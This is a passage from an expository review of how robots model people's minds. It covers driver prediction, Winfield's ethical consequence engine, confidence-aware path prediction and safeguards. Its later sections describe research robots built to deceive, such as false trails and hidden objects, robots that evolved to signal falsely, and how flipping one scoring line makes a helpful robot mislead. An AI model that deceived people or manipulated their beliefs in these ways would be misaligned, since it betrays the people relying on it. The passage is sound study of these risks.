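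where λ sets how much the car's ordinary driving counts. Suppose it starts out undecided, and expects an attentive driver to brake 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. If she brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises from 0.5 to 0.9 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.82. If the car had stayed in its lane, both kinds of driver would have carried on as before and it would have learned nothing. This is very much what Jung means by an action that is also a test, and it worked better than passive observation in simulation and in a user study. But the car makes the test in order to estimate a hidden state, so the example supports taking part and modelling minds together.

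The model of the driver is crude in other respects. The researchers represented distraction by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions, but a driver looking at her phone cares as much about crashing as anyone else and has just not seen the car. The difference matters if the car can sound its horn, which would help a driver who has not looked but not one who does not care. The program also assumes that the driver knows the car's plan in advance, so it cannot represent a false belief about what the car will do.

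In a simulated merge in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019), a car with a theory-of-mind model of the driver earned more reward than cars that learned to predict or respond to the driver without one. The simulated driver followed exactly the assumptions built into that model, so this was close to a best case. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) describes a planner that switches between simpler and richer models of the driver. That fits the mechanic's example, in which knowing her goal helped only when it would change the robot's choice.

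### Abandoning the term

In *Theory of Whose Mind?*, Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) argue that research on human-robot interaction should give up the concept of theory of mind. Their main objection is that psychologists developed much of the theory by claiming that autistic children lack the ability, and then used that supposed lack to define the ability. Elmadagli and Renoux consider this circular and harmful. They also object to roboticists who describe machines without social skills as autistic and speak of curing them.

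Critics cite several findings against the false-belief task as a measure of theory of mind in people. Many autistic people pass it, and some people who are not autistic fail. When an autistic person's score improves, parents and teachers do not report a matching improvement in social life. The task also depends heavily on language. Deaf children whose parents are native signers develop the ability to pass it at the usual age, while those in hearing families without native signers tend to develop it later.

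Elmadagli and Renoux also draw on the autistic scholar Damian Milton's "double-empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people each have difficulty understanding the other. Later research found that non-autistic people struggle to read the mental states of autistic people.

These are strong reasons not to treat one test score as a measure of somebody's social ability. They apply less to a robot's belief record, which can be right or wrong about where the mechanic thinks the wrench is, whatever psychologists conclude about autism. Elmadagli and Renoux "fully agree" that managing false beliefs and perspective-taking are necessary for collaboration, but they ask researchers to study these skills under their own names. Engineers would lose little by doing so, since "keeps track of what each person has seen" is more informative than "has theory of mind".

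This criticism matters more when designers try to give a robot general social intelligence, because they must then decide whose behaviour counts as normal. A robot that takes eye contact as a sign of attention will misjudge someone who listens best while looking away. It may repeat itself or report that the person was not following. Designers could check for such errors by measuring the robot's accuracy separately for people who differ from those in its training data.

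### Which tasks favour each side

Modelling a person's mind helps most when a mistake would have serious consequences and the person's behaviour won't reveal it in time. Hellou and colleagues give the example of someone baking a cake who reaches for the sugar, not knowing that a flatmate has swapped it with the salt. If the robot waits for something to go wrong before it steps in, it will be too late to save the cake.

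Suppose a cook's flatmate has swapped the sugar and the salt. A robot helping her may only need to know her goal. If it knows the recipe needs sugar, it can speak up when she reaches for the salt, without representing what she believes. A robot that also tracks her beliefs can warn her before she reaches, and can stay quiet if she saw the flatmate make the swap. Modelling other people also helps a self-driving car merge into traffic, because the car has to commit before it sees whether the other driver brakes, but there it mainly needs to model the driver's preferences.

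Jung's approach has the advantage when partners can correct each other quickly and easily. Two people carrying a table feel each other's pulls and adjust within a fraction of a second, so a wrong guess about which way the other wants to turn does little harm. Greetings and handovers are similar. A robot holding out a cup can wait for the person's grip to tighten, or withdraw the cup if she steps back, without inferring what she is thinking.

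Explaining something to a person requires both, since Pepper had to track what people believed to choose a useful correction and respond to their doubts to get them to accept it. An experimenter could separate the two effects by repeating the ball task with four versions of the robot, with or without a belief record and with or without a way to follow up a refusal, such as offering to open the box. The main measure would be how many people ended up with the right balls. If following up helped just as much without the record, that would favour Jung, since a robot can offer to open a box whenever somebody disagrees with it.

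## How modelling others affects safety

A robot that predicts where a person is going can step in before she gets hurt. It can also predict wrongly and cause an accident, or use its predictions to mislead her. Researchers in Winfield's laboratory turned a helpful robot into a misleading one by changing one line of code.

### Stepping in

In the corridor experiment, the consequence engine protected only the robot that used it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, extended it to protect others. If a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, for example, the engine simulates the robot's possible moves and scores the danger of each move to the robot and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

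| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move least dangerous to her. Here it turns right and bumps into her at low speed, which keeps her out of the hole.

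Winfield and colleagues tested this with two e-puck robots and a virtual hole. One robot, the proxy human, could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. In every run, the other robot left its own route and got in the way, which triggered the proxy human's obstacle avoidance and turned it away from the hole.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, repeated the test with NAO humanoids and added spoken orders. Their robot put the human's safety first, then obedience, then its own safety, following Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They ran four experiments of five trials each. The robot avoided a dangerous spot when it had no orders, went there when the proxy human told it to, and blocked the proxy human from walking there. When the proxy human was heading for danger but had ordered the robot to go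 elsewhere, the robot blocked the proxy human first and then carried out the order.

The robot assumed that the proxy human was heading for whichever place it faced, would walk there in a straight line, and would stop within half a metre of another robot. These assumptions held because the researchers had programmed the proxy human to behave that way. A real person may look at her phone as she walks, or step around a robot that blocks her path. The rescuing robot was also more than twice as fast as the proxy human, with a top speed of 0.08 metres per second against 0.03. To have the same advantage over someone walking at 1.4 metres per second, it would have to move at about 3.7 metres per second, a running pace.

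### Two people in danger

Winfield and colleagues then sent two proxy humans towards the hole at the same time. According to Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), the robot saved one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. The researchers had given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule.

The robot had time to save at least one proxy human, but it dithered. Its engine started afresh twice a second, and the robot changed direction whenever the other proxy human seemed to be in more danger. Suppose two people are each six seconds away from a robot, on opposite sides, and both will come to harm in ten seconds. If the robot drives towards one for three seconds and then turns back, it needs three seconds to return and six more to reach the other, so it arrives after twelve seconds, too late to save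 either. In the better runs, small differences in starting position and timing led the engine to detect one danger first.

Winfield reports that the NAO robot faced the same dilemma in five trials and switched options in three. To prevent needless switching, its program imposed the best option only if it scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. But this rule compares the options with one another and doesn't account for the progress the robot has made towards one of them.

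Like the corridor robot, the rescuer had no intention in Bratman's sense, so it never committed to saving one of the two proxy humans. It never failed when there was only one to save, so a robot that picked one at random and kept to that choice would probably have saved at least one nearly every time. Better predictions of the proxy humans would not have helped, because the robot already predicted correctly that both were in danger.

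### When position is enough

By default, the ethical robot treats a proxy human that is heading for danger as "irresponsible" and intervenes. In some of Winfield's experiments, it could first call out "danger!" If the proxy human answered "ok, understood", the robot changed its model of the proxy human to "responsible" and let it carry on. The proxy human might be on the same path in both cases, so the robot could not decide whether to intervene from position and speed alone.

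Suppose a mechanic is walking towards an open inspection pit in a workshop, and a delivery robot is coming the other way. If the robot only has to avoid hitting her, knowing her position is enough. Suppose it takes 0.8 seconds to brake and travels 0.4 metres in that time, and she walks at up to 1.5 metres per second. She covers at most 1.2 metres while it brakes, so if it starts braking before she is within 1.6 metres, it will have stopped by the time they meet, whatever she wants or believes.

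If the robot is also supposed to keep her from falling into the pit, it needs to know her goal. She may be about to climb down the ladder to work on a car, in which case blocking her would be a nuisance. Or she may be heading for the bench on the far side, in which case her belief about the pit matters too. If she saw the apprentice take the cover off, she will walk around the pit. If she was out of the room, she may think the cover is still on and step into the pit. Her position, speed and goal could be the same in both cases until it is almost too late to stop her.

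Winfield's robot avoids this problem by asking, which takes little computation and requires no record of what the person has seen. But "ok, understood" shows only that she heard something, and she may think the robot is warning her about a wet floor. The label "responsible" only causes the robot to leave her alone. If the robot had a record of where she believes the open pit is, it could predict that she will walk around it, and would have reason to act if she did not.

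A simpler robot could shout a warning at everyone who comes near, whether or not they already know about the danger. That might be enough for a pit that is rarely open, but in a busy workshop people would soon stop listening.

### Trusting the wrong model

A robot that is sure where someone will walk can pass close to her and save time, but if it is wrong, it has little room to correct the mistake. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a small quadcopter crossing a room in which a person was walking to a known destination. The person stepped around spilled coffee that the quadcopter did not know about. A quadcopter that remained confident she would walk straight kept its course and came dangerously close to her.

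Fisac and colleagues' solution reuses β, the rationality parameter from inverse planning. They treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model fits what the person is doing at the moment, and not of how rational she is. The robot considers several values of β and updates their probabilities after each step she takes:

P(β | step) ∝ P(step | β) × P(β)

Suppose the robot considers only two values. With the high one, she walks straight on 90% of the time and steps to each side 5% of the time. With the low one, all three moves are equally likely. If the robot starts by treating the two values as equally likely, it predicts a 62% chance that she will walk straight on. If she then steps to the left, the probability of the high value drops from 0.5 to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.33) ≈ 0.13, and the chance that she will next walk straight on drops to 41%. The robot now has to allow for more places she could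 be, so it gives her more room. If she starts walking straight again, its confidence recovers.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. With the coffee on the floor, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance. Versions with β fixed at a high or low value came closer to the person and took longer to reach their goal. When people walked to a destination that was not on the robot's list, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one finished several seconds sooner. When people behaved as expected, the three versions differed little.

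The people in the recordings could not react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people do not react to it. The planner accepts a plan if its estimated collision risk is at most 1%, but it bases that estimate only on the plan's riskiest moment. A plan with two separate moments of 0.9% each could therefore carry a total risk of almost 1.8% and still pass. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to make up for it.

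A robot cannot tell from a drop in confidence alone why its model of a person failed. The person might have seen spilled coffee, changed her destination or remembered that she left her keys behind. A robot that tracked her beliefs might work out that she had seen something it had missed. But a robot that lowers its confidence gives her more room whatever the reason, so this is a good fallback for a robot with a richer model too.

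In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) made this approach fast enough for several people at once. Their program estimates β and the destination together, simulates 8,192 possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor, each with its own destination and value of β, and counts where they end up. For one person, it can do this about 125 times a second. They tested it on a wheeled robot driving around a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people in it.

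Lu and colleagues attribute the remaining near-misses to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and what people did. The robot was also too cautious at first, because its predictions covered most of the free floor when several people were in the room. The researchers got it moving again by having the program assume that anyone standing still would not suddenly move fast, but this makes its predictions overconfident when someone standing at a shelf abruptly steps back. People also changed course because of the robot, which the model does not account for.

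A robot can detect a person with high confidence and still be unable to predict where she will walk. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) analyses 973 detections of objects and people. The system's average confidence was highest for people, at 0.87, and they were also the closest, at 0.91 metres. For cabinets at about the same distance, its confidence averaged 0.61. A robot that kept less distance from whatever it detected most confidently would therefore have gone closest to people.

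Confidence in a prediction also has to match how often such predictions come true. Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, study devices that help people with everyday activities by predicting what they are about to do. The predictor's raw confidence is often wrong, but correcting it after training reduced the mismatch about tenfold without changing accuracy. The device then helps only when its corrected confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise does nothing. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) also recommends checking confidence against observed accuracy. Waiting is a good policy when the user can manage without help for a moment, but for the robot beside the pit, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

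Complete certainty is worse still, since Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a driving program that started with zero probability of a hidden pedestrian didn't slow down, and it hit one. The higher the starting probability, the earlier and harder the program braked.

### Leaving a false trail

Some researchers have built robots that deceive on purpose. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) uses a broad definition of deception, "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". This definition includes a grasshopper whose colouring hides it from predators, although the grasshopper has no model of anybody.

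Their robot does model the agent it is trying to deceive, using a table of that agent's possible actions and what the agent would gain or lose by each. Suppose the robot hides in the left-hand of three corridors. In the robot's own table, an enemy gains 10 by searching the left corridor and loses 10 by searching either of the others. The robot leaves muddy tracks leading to the centre corridor. It then has a second table for the enemy's view, in which searching the centre gains 10.

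The second table comes close to a belief record. It contains what the enemy thinks is true, contradicts the robot's own table, and predicts where the enemy will go. In the experiment with real robots, the hider knocked over a marker on the way to one hiding place, then turned and hid in another. The seeker treated fallen markers as clues. The hider could have done this without the second table, because the behaviour rule "the seeker goes where the marker has fallen" would have worked just as well.

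Discover's *A hide and seek playing robot learns how to lie* reports that the hider's false trail worked in 75% of 20 trials. A seeker that guessed at random would have gone to the wrong place two times in three, so that figure alone is weak evidence. The five failures are more informative, because they all happened when the hider had trouble knocking over the right markers, so the false trail seems to have worked whenever the hider managed to leave it.

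Robots can also come to deceive without anyone intending it. Wagner and Arkin describe an experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which robots' signals evolved over many generations. When the robots in a colony were genetically different and were selected individually rather than by colony, some evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not. Wagner and Arkin do not suggest that these robots modelled what the others believed.

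### Choosing what a person will believe

Gray and Breazeal (2014), in *Manipulating Mental States Through Physical Action*, built a robot that acted to manipulate a person's beliefs. The robot and a person played a game in which each had a football and a cylinder and had to carry one of them to a goal area. The robot won if they chose different objects; otherwise the person won. Screens hid each player's objects and goal area from the other, but the players could see each other while moving from the objects to the goal. The robot went first, so it was at a disadvantage if the person saw what it was carrying.

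The robot always had to deliver the cylinder. The researchers changed only what it was supposed to make the person believe.

| What the person should believe | What the robot did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has the football and not the cylinder | Carried the football in view and the cylinder behind its back | The person plays the football and loses |
| Nothing about the cylinder | Carried the cylinder behind its back | The person has to guess |
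| No requirement | Carried the cylinder in view | The person plays the cylinder and wins |

To find these actions, the robot did the following:

1. It simulated a sequence of its own movements, including where its body and the objects would be at each moment.
2. It worked out what the person would be able to see from where she stood.
3. It used this to update a record of her beliefs, like the one Leonardo kept.
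4. It searched for a sequence after which her record would match the goal.

The robot relied more on its belief record here than in the hide-and-seek trials. The researchers specified a belief, and the robot found a way to produce it. When they specified a different belief, the same search produced different behaviour. A robot could win this one game with a behaviour rule such as "people copy the object they see", but it could not use that rule to work out which hand to hide.

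Gray and Breazeal point out that the same method would work for cooperation. A robot that puts a wrench on the table for the mechanic may block her view with its arm, so it should choose a movement that lets her see the wrench. Because deceiving and informing use the same method, it is hard to remove the capacity for one and keep the other. Deception may not deter people, either, since participants in Gray and Breazeal's user study were more willing to team up with a robot that could manipulate mental states.

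### One changed line

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that a small change in code can make a helpful robot harmful. A NAO robot standing in for a person walked towards one of two buttons without information about which one carried a reward. A second NAO had this information and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. It inferred the first robot's goal from its direction of movement, then simulated and scored all five options. The three versions of the second robot differed only in the line of code that calculated the score from q_h, how good the outcome was for the "person", and q_e, how good it was for the robot.

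| Version | Score | If the "person" heads for the right button | If the "person" heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | q_e | Goes to the right button and blocks the way | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

Only the aggressive version deceives, and it does so without a belief record. Its program assumes that the other robot will go wherever it points, which the other robot did because Vanderelst and Winfield had programmed it to. People are less compliant, and most of those Pepper corrected did not believe it, although it was right. To mislead a person who doubts it, a robot would have to know what she has seen and what she thinks the robot knows.

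A competitive robot needs even less, since it only has to predict where the other will go and get there first. In these experiments, the robot with the most detailed model of the other's beliefs deceived most thoroughly, but simple deception worked as long as the target was predictable.

In the 2018 version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield go further and express "serious doubts" about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They argue that a few explicit ethical rules give an attacker an easy target. But the danger comes from scoring actions by their predicted outcomes, which a robot can do without any ethical rules. The corridor robot subtracts a large penalty from the score of any action that brings it too close to another robot. If someone changed the minus sign to a plus, it would seek out near-collisions. Leaving ethics out of a car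 that predicts pedestrians' movements would therefore not remove the risk.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard Vanderelst and Winfield discuss is to give users no access to a robot's ethical settings. This prevents mistakes by owners and support engineers, but not hacking or misuse by a dishonest manufacturer. Encryption makes hacking harder until someone steals the key. A robot could also check its rules against a secure server. In the 2016 paper, a robot that failed the check would shut down, and in the 2018 version it would carry on without its ethical rules. Neither response is safe in every situation, because a car that shuts down in traffic is a hazard and a robot without its ethical rules would let the mechanic walk into the pit.

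Vanderelst and Winfield have some hope that published standards and the fear of a scandal will restrain manufacturers, though they cite Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions as an example of what companies may do anyway. They conclude that engineering can't prevent misuse and that laws are needed. In Evarts (2021), *Robot Displays a Glimmer of Empathy to a Partner Robot*, Hod Lipson warns that robots able to anticipate how people think may also learn to manipulate their thoughts. He likewise hopes that policymakers will keep the technology in check.

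Formal verification offers stronger assurance about the program. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to show that a model of the ethical consequence engine protects people from harm when it can. This check would catch a reversed sign if someone ran it on the code installed in the robot. It wouldn't catch a wrong prediction about a person, because the proof takes the engine's predictions as given. The researchers also say that their ranking of people and outcomes is too simple for conflicts such as the one between privacy and a duty to report, and that somebody else has to decide the ranking.

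A robot like Gray and Breazeal's would allow a more direct check, because it stores both its own beliefs and those it expects its actions to produce in the person. A designer could block any action that would leave the robot's record of the person's beliefs contradicting its own beliefs. That would stop the robot from displaying the football while hiding the cylinder, but not from just hiding the cylinder, which leaves the person ignorant but not mistaken. The check also wouldn't work on the hide-and-seek robot if that robot relied on a behaviour rule, or on Floreano's signalling robots, because there would be no record of the other's beliefs to compare.
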